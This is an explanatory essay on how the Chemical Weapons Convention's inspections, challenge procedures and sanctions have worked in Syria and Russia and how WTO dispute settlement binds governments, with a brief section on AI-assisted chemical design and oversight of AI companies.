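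For plants that make Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW chooses sites by a weighted lottery. Each year, a country can receive at most three of these visits plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. The limit is therefore 13 for a country with 200 sites and 20 for one with 1,000. If all 1,000 sites were large enough to inspect, each would expect one visit every 50 years. Inspections this rare might make a company nervous about lying, but they would catch few cheats by themselves.

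India gets at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the thiodiglycol plant. The notice period would be 120 hours for a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant. India can reject individual inspectors in advance without giving a reason, but it cannot remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of the visit. The inspectors have diplomatic immunity and bring their own approved equipment, which Indian officials may examine at the point of entry.

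After a briefing of no more than three hours, the team has up to 96 hours on site. Officials may accompany the team throughout. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escort officers to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts.

The inspectors check that the plant isn't making any Schedule 1 chemical, that its output matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to make weapons. They can follow the process from the raw materials store, along the pipes and past the outside of the reaction vessels, to the waste treatment area. They can also read records and interview staff with officials present. They may not operate the plant, and they must ask its staff or officials to take photographs.

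Plant staff or officials normally take the samples too, while the inspectors watch. Where possible, the team analyses the samples on site, and India may keep a portion of each. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must analyse it, which guards against a mistake by one of them. The laboratories must take proficiency tests to keep that approval, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing from the World Federation of United Nations Associations.

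Before leaving, the team goes over its preliminary findings with Indian officials and gives them a written copy. It completes a confidential final report within ten days, and India may attach comments. If something remains unclear, the OPCW's Director-General asks India to explain. If India cannot, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council without delay.

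All of this begins with a declaration, however, and a government that builds a secret weapons plant will not declare it.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

To detect secret plants, the treaty allows one party to request a challenge inspection on another party's territory at short notice. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the request can name any site, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls these inspections the most significant part of the treaty.

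A government that suspects a violation should first ask the other state for an explanation, which that state must give within ten days. But it has the right to request a challenge inspection without waiting. Only governments can request one, though OPCW staff who suspect a hidden plant can report their doubts to the Executive Council.

The accusing government sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, stating its evidence and which rules it thinks the other state may have broken. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If an inspection instead needed 31 votes to go ahead, the accused state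 could block it with the support of only about ten Council members.

The inspection must then keep to a timetable. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives these deadlines for an undeclared site:

| Hours from the team's arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
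| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| 12 after | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 after | The state accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another |
| 36 after | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
| 108 after | The state lets the team inside |
| 192 after | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

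The last figure allows the full 84 hours for an inspection that starts at the latest possible moment.

The boundary can cause the longest delay. If the accused state proposes its own, it must enclose the whole requested area, so the state can't use it to exclude a suspicious building. But the state can use it to keep the team further away while the two sides negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the state's boundary becomes final, but the state must still give access inside the requested one. At a declared site with an established boundary, there is much less to negotiate. The team must reach that boundary within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and can usually enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

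A state could thus have five days between learning which undeclared site the team wants to see and letting the team in. For the first 24 hours nobody has to record the vehicles that leave, and for the next 24 the state may keep the record itself. After the team arrives, it is still not allowed to search people or their private cars as they leave. Someone could probably remove documents or a few flasks, but a production line would be harder to move. The team can also sample air, soil and waste water just outside the boundary while it waits.

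In the repeated game described earlier, a challenge inspection shortens only the last part of the delay before discovery, to days. Some government must first become suspicious and work out which site to name, which could take years.

### How managed access protects secrets

Few governments would open a military base to foreigners who could look at everything. Managed access is the treaty's compromise, a set of rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may:

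- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter at random;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or the products these break down into;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host must still allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing there relates to the accusation, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security but may not use them to hide a breach.

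The limit on sampling makes compliance with the general purpose criterion harder to check. An instrument that reports only scheduled chemicals would miss a new, unscheduled agent, even though the treaty bans it as a weapon. Inspectors would then have to rely on other signs, such as munitions or unusual protective equipment.

No citizen of the accusing or accused state may join the inspection team. The accuser may propose an observer, whom the host may refuse, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report. They must also assess how far the host cooperated, so a state that uses managed access to obstruct them risks an unfavorable report. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return, and the final report goes to every party to the treaty. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right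 to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the inspection's cost.

The OPCW investigates the alleged use of chemical weapons under a separate procedure with even shorter deadlines. If a team has not left within 24 hours of a request, the Director-General must explain the delay to the Council. Investigators may visit hospitals and refugee camps, interview victims, and take blood and tissue samples. If the case involves a state outside the treaty, the OPCW works with the UN Secretary-General.

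### Benefits of membership and the cost of staying out

The treaty also gives states reasons to join by restricting trade with those that don't. A party may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to any state outside the treaty. Since 2000, three years after it took effect, the treaty has also barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with these states. Parties may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a state outside the treaty only if its government certifies who will use them and for what, and promises not to pass them on.

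These rules put some commercial pressure on states outside the treaty, though less than a general trade embargo would. One criterion for listing a chemical in Schedule 2 is that industry doesn't produce it in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains the chemicals that companies trade in bulk, and the treaty requires only a certificate for those. A large exporter of specialist chemicals would have more to lose from the restrictions than a state with a small chemical industry, which might hardly notice them.

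Parties also promise not to keep restrictions on one another that hamper peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with the treaty. They have a right to take part in exchanges of equipment and scientific information. These provisions matter especially to poorer countries, which might otherwise see the treaty as a way for established chemical powers to keep their lead.

A party that suffers a chemical attack, or is threatened with one, can ask for help such as detectors, protective clothing, antidotes and decontamination equipment. Each party must either pay into a voluntary fund, agree with the OPCW to supply aid on demand, or declare what aid it could offer. The Director-General must begin investigating within 24 hours of a request and normally report within 72 hours. The Executive Council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide, by simple majority, whether to provide further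 help. If there is enough proof of victims and the need is urgent, the Director-General can send emergency aid before the Council decides.

Help of this kind should also lower the payoff that a secret stockpile could bring, whereas inspections make the stockpile harder to keep secret.

### Who decides?

The Conference of the States Parties is the highest of the OPCW's three organs. It meets at least once a year unless it decides otherwise, and each party has one vote. It approves the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote by 24 hours for further talks, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

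The Executive Council handles compliance between these meetings. Its 41 members serve two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. Sixteen seats normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the countries that undergo most of the inspections have strong influence. No member has a veto. Most substantive decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

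The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. The Director-General who leads it can serve at most two four-year terms. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Member states pay for the organisation on a scale based on their UN contributions, and a state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote.

The Secretariat gathers facts, but governments interpret them and decide how to respond. For example, an inspector can report that a sample contained sarin, but the Council and the Conference decide whether its owner has broken the treaty. Their members' alliances, trade and rivalries may influence that decision.

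### What happens after a breach?

If the Council has doubts about a state's compliance, it first consults that state and can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. It can also inform all parties, refer the case to the Conference and recommend measures. If the state misses the deadline, the Conference may act on the Council's recommendation and suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty, as it did to Syria in 2021.

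The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids depriving any party of membership, so a state that violates it can be suspended but not expelled. Expulsion would free the state from inspection, while a suspended state still has to submit declarations and admit inspectors.

For serious breaches, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, to the parties, but it cannot order them to act. The OPCW has no troops or police, and it cannot fine a government, seize its weapons or put it on trial. Parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if all sides agree, though the OPCW can ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it.

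A state can also withdraw by giving 90 days' notice and explaining which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty has no procedure for rejecting the explanation. A state that leaves remains bound by its other obligations, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war.

The Conference must refer particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If such a case is also urgent, the Executive Council must refer it to them directly. The Security Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force, unless Russia or another permanent member vetoes the resolution. After a veto, other states would decide for themselves whether to cut off trade, expel diplomats or do nothing.

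## How well has the Chemical Weapons Convention worked?

On 7 July 2023, workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapon that any state party had declared. The OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304.34 tonnes, all verified by its inspectors. NACWC, India's National Authority, notes that the total came from only eight states. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of it. Russia missed the final 2012 deadline by five years and the United States by eleven, and neither faced much of a penalty.

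The treaty has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed but never ratified. South Sudan is a young state with little chemical industry. The other three have long-standing military rivals, so they are among the states one would most expect to want chemical weapons.

The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year until it cut the number during the pandemic. It planned 200 in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 a year at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. The revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 again, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

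Some chemical munitions that Japan left in China during the Second World War also remain, and the treaty obliges Japan to destroy them. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state media article, reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027.

The bigger problem with the tonnage figure is that it counts only the weapons that states declared. Nobody knows how much they hid, so we can't calculate what share of the world's chemical weapons has been destroyed. The inspection figures have a similar limit because routine inspections cover declared plants. At least two of the eight states that declared stockpiles, Libya and Syria, did not declare everything, and Syria hid far more than Libya. Libya declared its weapons in 2004, but after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the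 new authorities found mustard-gas shells that he had hidden.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with nerve agent into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Al-jnaidi (2026), in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تعيد لسوريا كامل حقوقها وامتيازاتها*, reports more than 1,400 civilians killed and 10,000 injured. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, which supported President Bashar al-Assad, then agreed with the United States on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the treaty on 14 September. Later that month the UN Security Council passed Resolution 2118, which promised measures against Syria if it used chemical weapons again or failed to comply.

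Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014, during the country's civil war, ships carried the most dangerous of them abroad, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

Inspectors soon doubted Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues with Syria since 2014 and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Semafor's *US funding freeze impacts Syrian chemical weapons clean-up* reports that at least 360 tons of mustard gas and five tons of sarin ingredients went missing during the removal. The missing mustard gas alone would equal more than a quarter of the declared stockpile.

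Assad's forces kept attacking with sarin and chlorine. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the attackers, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over these findings in February 2017. That April a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and the team blamed the government for that too. Russia vetoed the team's renewal three times in October and November, and the team's mandate ran out. The Council never imposed the measures it had promised in 2013.

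In June 2018 the parties to the convention then voted by 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the job of naming the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do so. Russia called the team illegitimate, and in 2019 it tried to block the whole OPCW budget because it included money for the team. The budget passed by 106 votes to 19, with China also voting against it, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*. Russia has since withheld the part of its dues that pays for the team, as its foreign ministry confirmed in Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023).

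Someone who fears an AI agency could fairly cite this episode in support of Thiel's worry that limited institutions grow. A majority gave the OPCW a power that the original treaty did not spell out, over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council. But the new power only lets the OPCW publicly name those it finds responsible for an attack. Assad's government kept the OPCW's investigators out of Syria for as long as he ruled, so they had to build their cases from outside.

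In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and settle the open questions about its first declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which it had never done to a member before. Assad still did not comply. Other governments had by then known for years that he was cheating. In the terms of the repeated game, they discovered the cheating fairly quickly but never responded effectively.

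A rebel victory in December 2024 changed the situation. The new government let the inspectors in, and they learned that more than 100 places besides the 26 declared ones may have played a part in the weapons programme. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) says that Assad's officials deliberately left important elements of the programme undeclared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August Syria destroyed 42 munitions under their supervision, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* and British officials. The OPCW reported in May that Syria's army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

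On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's suspended rights, which Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) describes as a reward for cooperation. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the measures first, and in late May it had still completed none. However, in November 2025 the Conference had relaxed that rule by letting the Council take "any progress made" into account. The Council said its decision sets no precedent, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تعيد حقوق سورية إثر 5 سنوات من تعليقها*. Reinstating Syria seems sensible, because the new government needs outside help to find what its predecessor hid. But the only suspension in the treaty's history ended through a change of government and then a political judgement, before Syria had met the original terms.

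### Russia

The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, somebody put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after contact with the poison. Britain blames Russian operatives. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, and the OPCW found traces of a Novichok-type agent in samples taken from him in a Berlin hospital. 45eNord.ca's *Empoisonnement au Novitchok et attaques au sarin* (2020) reports that 55 countries condemned the poisoning, while Russia accused the West of politicising the OPCW's work.

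In both cases the OPCW identified the chemical but not who had used it. The 2018 decision lets the organisation help a country identify who carried out a chemical attack on its territory, but only if that country asks. Navalny was poisoned in Russia, which did not want to make such a request. Routine inspections would not have helped either, because they are suited to factories and stockpiles, and an assassin needs a few grams at most.

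Britain now says that Russia "highly likely" killed Navalny in prison in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in South American frogs. Russia denies this. In July 2026 the European Union acted on similar suspicions by sanctioning six Russians whom it links to the development of chemical weapons, including epibatidine. Its chemical weapons sanctions cover 31 people and six organisations, and it has extended the legal basis for them to October 2031, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026). Those on the list cannot enter the EU or use their assets there, restrictions that the OPCW has no power to order.

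The evidence from the war in Ukraine is more extensive, though it mostly concerns a weaker chemical. Ukraine has asked the OPCW to test material from the front line. Two laboratories working separately found CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in warfare, in grenades and soil, according to OPCW reports of November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and the OPCW checked that nobody had tampered with them afterwards. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals, so it did not report who fired the grenades. Russia has made its own accusations against Ukraine.

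In November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation that blames Russian forces. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met the organisation's standards. That makes it stronger than an ordinary wartime accusation, but it is not an OPCW finding against Russia. Britain and Ukraine want the OPCW to identify those responsible.

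Parties must declare the riot control agents they hold, but they need not accept regular inspections of them. The Director-General told the parties in 2025 that his staff therefore cannot verify that governments keep these chemicals for police work.

### The 2026 conference and the missing money

At the parties' latest annual conference, held in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth year in a row to regain a seat on the Executive Council. It got 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, and its support has fallen steadily since 2023, when it got 65 votes and missed a seat by one, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia's ambassador complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* that states with shared military commitments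 now hold more than a third of the seats. He has a point about the numbers, since 14 of the 41 members acting together can block most substantive decisions, though they cannot pass anything on their own.

Losing these elections is embarrassing for Russia, which once had the world's largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons. But the losses have not visibly changed its behavior, and they leave the Council without the country whose compliance is most in dispute.

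The more urgent problem at the conference was money. The OPCW lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution by October, as The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports. The organisation has used up its €8 million reserve. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said she would pause operations in December, which could include missions to Syria. Inspectors may therefore be unable to afford visits to Assad's hidden sites just as they have gained access to them. A state can weaken a treaty of this kind by paying late, without cheating or withdrawing.

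The parties can still agree on some things. The Council unanimously backed the revised 2027 budget before the conference met, and it also agreed to improve the OPCW's ability to analyse biological toxins such as epibatidine. Two years earlier, the annual conference ended without adopting a report of its proceedings, according to the OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024).

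### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's main tool against secret plants, even though the United States has accused both Russia and Iran of keeping illegal chemical weapons programmes. The OPCW stays ready to carry one out, and its readiness was still on the Executive Council's agenda in 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

This is partly because governments have had other ways to investigate. In Syria, a 2013 Executive Council decision already allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites that Assad had not declared. In Ukraine, the evidence is on the battlefield, and finding CS in a Russian depot would prove little, since Russia can lawfully hold it for its police.

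Requesting a challenge inspection after the Salisbury attack would have carried risks for Britain, although the attack looks like a better occasion for one. Britain would have had to name a site, which might have exposed an intelligence source, and Russia could have had about five days to clear away a small quantity of poison. Russia could also have asked to inspect Porton Down, the British defence laboratory near Salisbury, in return.

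The worst result for an accuser is an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival is hiding weapons at a site, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding any that were there. The chance of a discovery is then only 35%. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still think there is about a 54% chance (0.35 ÷ 0.65) that the rival is guilty, but the rival can now cite an official report against anyone who repeats the charge. A cautious government would therefore rather act on its suspicion through sanctions than request an inspection.

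Supporters of the treaty can reply that an unused right may still deter, because a state planning a large secret factory has to consider that any of 192 other parties could send inspectors to it. This may well be true, and the record of zero requests is consistent with it. But this deterrence depends on the belief that somebody would eventually request an inspection. No party has done so in nearly thirty years, even after a nerve agent attack in a British city, so that belief has presumably weakened.

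### New chemicals and AI

Soviet scientists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War, and one of them described the programme publicly in the early 1990s, but the agents stayed off the treaty's lists until after the Salisbury attack. The parties, including Russia, agreed by consensus in November 2019 to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. These were the first additions since states negotiated the treaty. The procedure works even between governments that are accusing each other of murder, but it took a crisis to start it. Epibatidine is still not on any of the lists, so no one has to declare it, although using it as a weapon is illegal.

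AI could widen this gap between what the treaty bans and what inspectors look for. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) summarises a report on the subject that the OPCW published in March 2026. AI tools can predict how toxic a molecule is and suggest ways to make it, and people with less training can now do work that once needed experts. The OPCW is concerned that the same tools could make it easier to design chemicals for use as weapons.

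Someone with a design for a chemical weapon must still obtain the ingredients and handle them safely, and the treaty's controls on precursors remain useful at that stage. They would be less useful if software could find a synthesis route that starts from unlisted ingredients, because customs officers and inspectors would then have little to notice.

Sofi's main complaint is that the OPCW has no authority over AI companies. The OPCW wants their cooperation, but it cannot make them hand over their safety tests or consult anyone before releasing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited their own specialists in chemical risks, who answer to their employers. Sofi wants the law to require companies to submit their safety tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

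The complaint is correct, but the OPCW has no direct authority over chemical companies either. Its inspectors can enter an Indian solvent plant because India promised to declare such plants and then bound the company through Indian law. No government has made a comparable promise about AI models. If the United States wanted OPCW experts to see its AI companies' chemical tests, Congress could require it without changing the treaty. Making this an international duty would require a new agreement. The parties could discuss it at their next five-yearly review, in 2028, and Britain has asked for that review to take account of AI.

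### Did the ban change what governments did?

Skeptics can argue that the treaty mostly collected weapons that their owners no longer wanted. The United States decided in the 1980s to destroy its ageing stockpile, and in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union that both would stop production and make deep cuts. American and Soviet stockpiles account for nearly all of the tonnage destroyed under the treaty. Most of the states that still had a military interest in chemical weapons stayed out. Assad joined to avoid air strikes and kept part of his arsenal, and if the British and Ukrainian charges are right, Russia has also kept what it found useful. Chemical weapons are of limited value to a strong modern army, so giving them up is less of a sacrifice.

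There is much truth in this, but it understates the treaty's effect. The 1990 agreement would have let each superpower keep 5,000 tonnes, and it never came into force. The convention brought both countries' declared stocks to zero under international inspection. India denied having chemical weapons until it joined, then declared about 1,000 tonnes and destroyed them. South Korea destroyed its stockpile even though North Korea, which most experts believe has a large one, refuses to join. South Korea's alliance with the United States made that easier, but without the treaty it could have kept its weapons.

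Even in Syria, removing 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons probably saved many lives. Assad's later chemical attacks killed dozens of people at a time, far fewer than the attack at Ghouta. The OPCW could carry out the removal because it already had trained inspectors and agreed procedures.

On balance, the convention has been very good at helping willing governments disarm together and prove it to one another, but poor at stopping a government determined to cheat, especially when a permanent member of the Security Council protects it. The convention has probably made some governments more willing to disarm than they would have been alone, but it did not make Assad willing. He gave up his declared weapons under the threat of American bombing, and inspectors began to find the ones he had hidden only after rebels had driven him out.

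## How do World Trade Organization rules bind governments, and where do they fail?

The chemical weapons treaty leaves its parties to decide case by case how to respond when a government breaks it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules set out in advance who judges whether a government has broken them, how long it has to comply, and how much the injured side may retaliate by restricting trade if it doesn't. For about 25 years, this made trade rules easier to enforce than most international law. Since December 2019, though, the WTO's appeals court has lacked the judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

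### Two rules against discrimination

Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a WTO member that lowers its duty on one country's product must normally do the same for every other member, as the Indian Economic Service's *Most-favoured-nation (MFN)* explains. In 1979, for example, Spain began charging a 7% duty on the kinds of coffee that Brazil mostly sold, while milder Colombian kinds came in free. Brazil complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO later absorbed. In 1981 a panel found that the coffees were like products and that Spain had discriminated.

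Under the national treatment rule, a government may charge a duty at the border, but after that it must treat a foreign product no worse than a similar domestic one. Japan used to tax vodka more heavily than shochu, a clear spirit made in Japan. In 1996 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against Japan because the two drinks were alike and competed for the same customers.

Members also promise a maximum tariff for each product. Without the two rules against discrimination, a government could cancel the benefit of that promise by taxing imports domestically or giving another country a better deal. WTO (1996) points out that most-favoured-nation treatment helps countries with little economic leverage, because they get the best terms that stronger countries negotiate. More than 80% of world trade in goods took place on most-favoured-nation terms, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's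 *Why the most-favoured nation principle matters for business* (2025), published a month before President Trump's large tariff increases of April 2025. There are exceptions, notably for free trade areas, help to poorer countries and national security.

### From complaint to retaliation

A government that thinks another has broken World Trade Organization rules can pursue a dispute through six stages. Companies cannot bring cases, so Boeing, for instance, had to persuade the US government to act for it.

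| Stage | What happens | Time limit in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments try to settle | 60 days, after which the complainant can request a panel |
| Panel | Three experts, or sometimes five, judge the case | Normally six months |
| Appeal | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members review points of law | Normally 60 days, at most 90 |
| Adoption | The membership accepts the ruling unless every member objects | 60 days for a panel report, 30 after an appeal |
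| Compliance | The loser changes its policy | A "reasonable period", usually up to 15 months |
| Retaliation | The winner asks permission to withdraw trade benefits | 60 days for arbitrators to set the amount, if the loser disputes it |

The panel is supposed to take no more than nine months, even in a slow case, according to the Cato Institute (2019). The two governments usually help choose the panellists, but if they cannot agree, the WTO's Director-General appoints them. The WTO's *A unique contribution* stresses that the aim is to settle disputes rather than to pass judgement, and many cases end in the first stage.

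The rule for adopting panel reports makes the rest of the process hard to stop. Under the old GATT, a report was adopted only if every government agreed, including the one that had lost. European negotiators conceded in 1988 that this might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*. Since 1995, a report has been adopted unless every government agrees to reject it, including the one that won. The chemical weapons treaty uses a milder version of this rule for stopping challenge inspections.

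If the losing government still does not comply, it can offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on something else. Otherwise the winner may ask permission to retaliate, which the members can again refuse only unanimously. The winner then raises its own tariffs on the loser's goods, by an amount that should match the trade it is losing. The WTO itself collects no fines and imposes no tariffs. The winner should start with the sector in dispute, but it may turn to others, or even stop protecting the loser's patents and copyrights, if tariffs would be useless.

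### Seventeen years of Airbus and Boeing

In October 2004 the United States complained that European governments were subsidising Airbus, mainly through cheap loans to develop new aircraft. The European Union complained about American support for Boeing, including research contracts and Washington State tax breaks. Both complaints largely succeeded. Each side then changed some of its policies and claimed to have complied. Each challenged the other's claim, and the judges found that neither had done enough.

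In October 2019 arbitrators authorised the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year over government loans to Airbus, the largest award in the WTO's history. The United States imposed tariffs of 10% on European aircraft, later raised to 15%, and 25% on goods such as wine, cheese and single malt Scotch whisky. A year later the European Union won the right to retaliate against $4 billion of trade a year, and it put similar tariffs on Boeing's planes and on American farm products, spirits and tractors. Targeting exporters who had no part in the dispute, such as Scottish distillers, is deliberate, or at least useful, because they will press their own government to settle.

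In June 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years and agreed on principles for financing large aircraft. Neither side returned the subsidies or admitted that it had broken the rules. They acted partly out of concern about China's support for its own aircraft industry.

The case is often cited as proof that trade law can restrain even the largest economies, and in a sense it is, because each government waited for permission and kept within its award. But it took 15 years for anyone to face a penalty. In the repeated game described earlier, the two sides discovered the cheating at once (k was close to zero), but r, the time needed for an effective response, was very long.

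### Who can afford to retaliate

The threat of retaliation works faster when it comes from a large market. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American trade, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that Bush needed to win the next year. He lifted the tariffs in December. By then they had illegally protected American steelmakers for about 21 months, and nobody compensated the foreign ones. WTO retaliation normally covers only the harm that continues after the deadline for compliance.

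Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies in 2005, and in 2009 the WTO allowed it to retaliate. Brazil listed American goods for higher tariffs and prepared to suspend some American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it continued to subsidize its own. In 2014 it settled the case for another $300 million.

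Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against the United States, whose restrictions on online gambling broke a promise to open that market. Antigua said it was losing more than $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 the arbitrators set the figure at $21 million. Tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans and barely affected American exporters. The WTO therefore let Antigua suspend American copyrights and patents instead, and confirmed this in 2013. Antigua has never done so, perhaps because it depends on American tourists and wants to avoid a quarrel.

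Chad Bown tested whether these cases are typical in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2004). He studied disputes from 1973 to 1998 and measured success by how much the losing government's imports of the disputed product rose afterwards, which is a better test than asking the government whether it had complied. Complainants did better when the losing government depended more on their markets, as one would expect if fear of retaliation drives compliance. This finding gives less support to the idea that governments comply out of respect for law.

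### Compliance and trade in numbers

Most governments that lose a WTO case eventually comply. Bruce Wilson, who ran the WTO's legal division, reviewed the first 12 years of rulings in a 2007 article. Roughly nine in ten had found a violation. In nearly all of those cases the losing government said it would comply, and in most it had already done so. Wilson was an insider, however, and his count relies largely on formal steps such as a new law or a notice of settlement. It also covers only violations that some government chose to litigate, so it leaves out subsidies that no one discovers or that hurt only countries without lawyers to spare. The tonnage of destroyed chemical weapons similarly leaves out violations that never come to light.

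Economists have argued for two decades about whether WTO membership increases trade. They mostly use gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a shared language. They then check whether members trade more than predicted. Andrew Rose did this for 175 countries over about 50 years in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004) and found little sign that members trade more.

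Later studies that used different methods did find that membership increased trade. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei (2007) separated rich from poor members and open sectors from protected ones. They estimated that the system had more than doubled world trade, but that the increase came mainly from rich countries, which had actually cut their tariffs, while poorer members had often joined without promising much. Mario Larch and colleagues (2019) included domestic sales, because a country that lowers tariffs for everyone may not shift its trade between members and non-members, but it will buy more from abroad and less at home. They estimated that membership raised trade between members by 171% on average, and trade with non-members by 88%.

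The later designs seem better suited to the question, although governments that join may already have meant to open their markets, and no gravity model fully removes this problem. The finding about poor members is more useful for anyone designing an agreement, because these members gained trade where they had made commitments and gained little from membership alone.

### How one member stopped the appeals

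WTO members must agree unanimously to reject a ruling, but also to appoint an appeal judge, so a single government can block appointments. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes how the United States refused to agree to new judges as the old ones' terms ran out from 2017. By December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a case, and that judge left in late 2020. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the start of a selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026. Some 130 countries supported the proposal to start selection when it came up in February.

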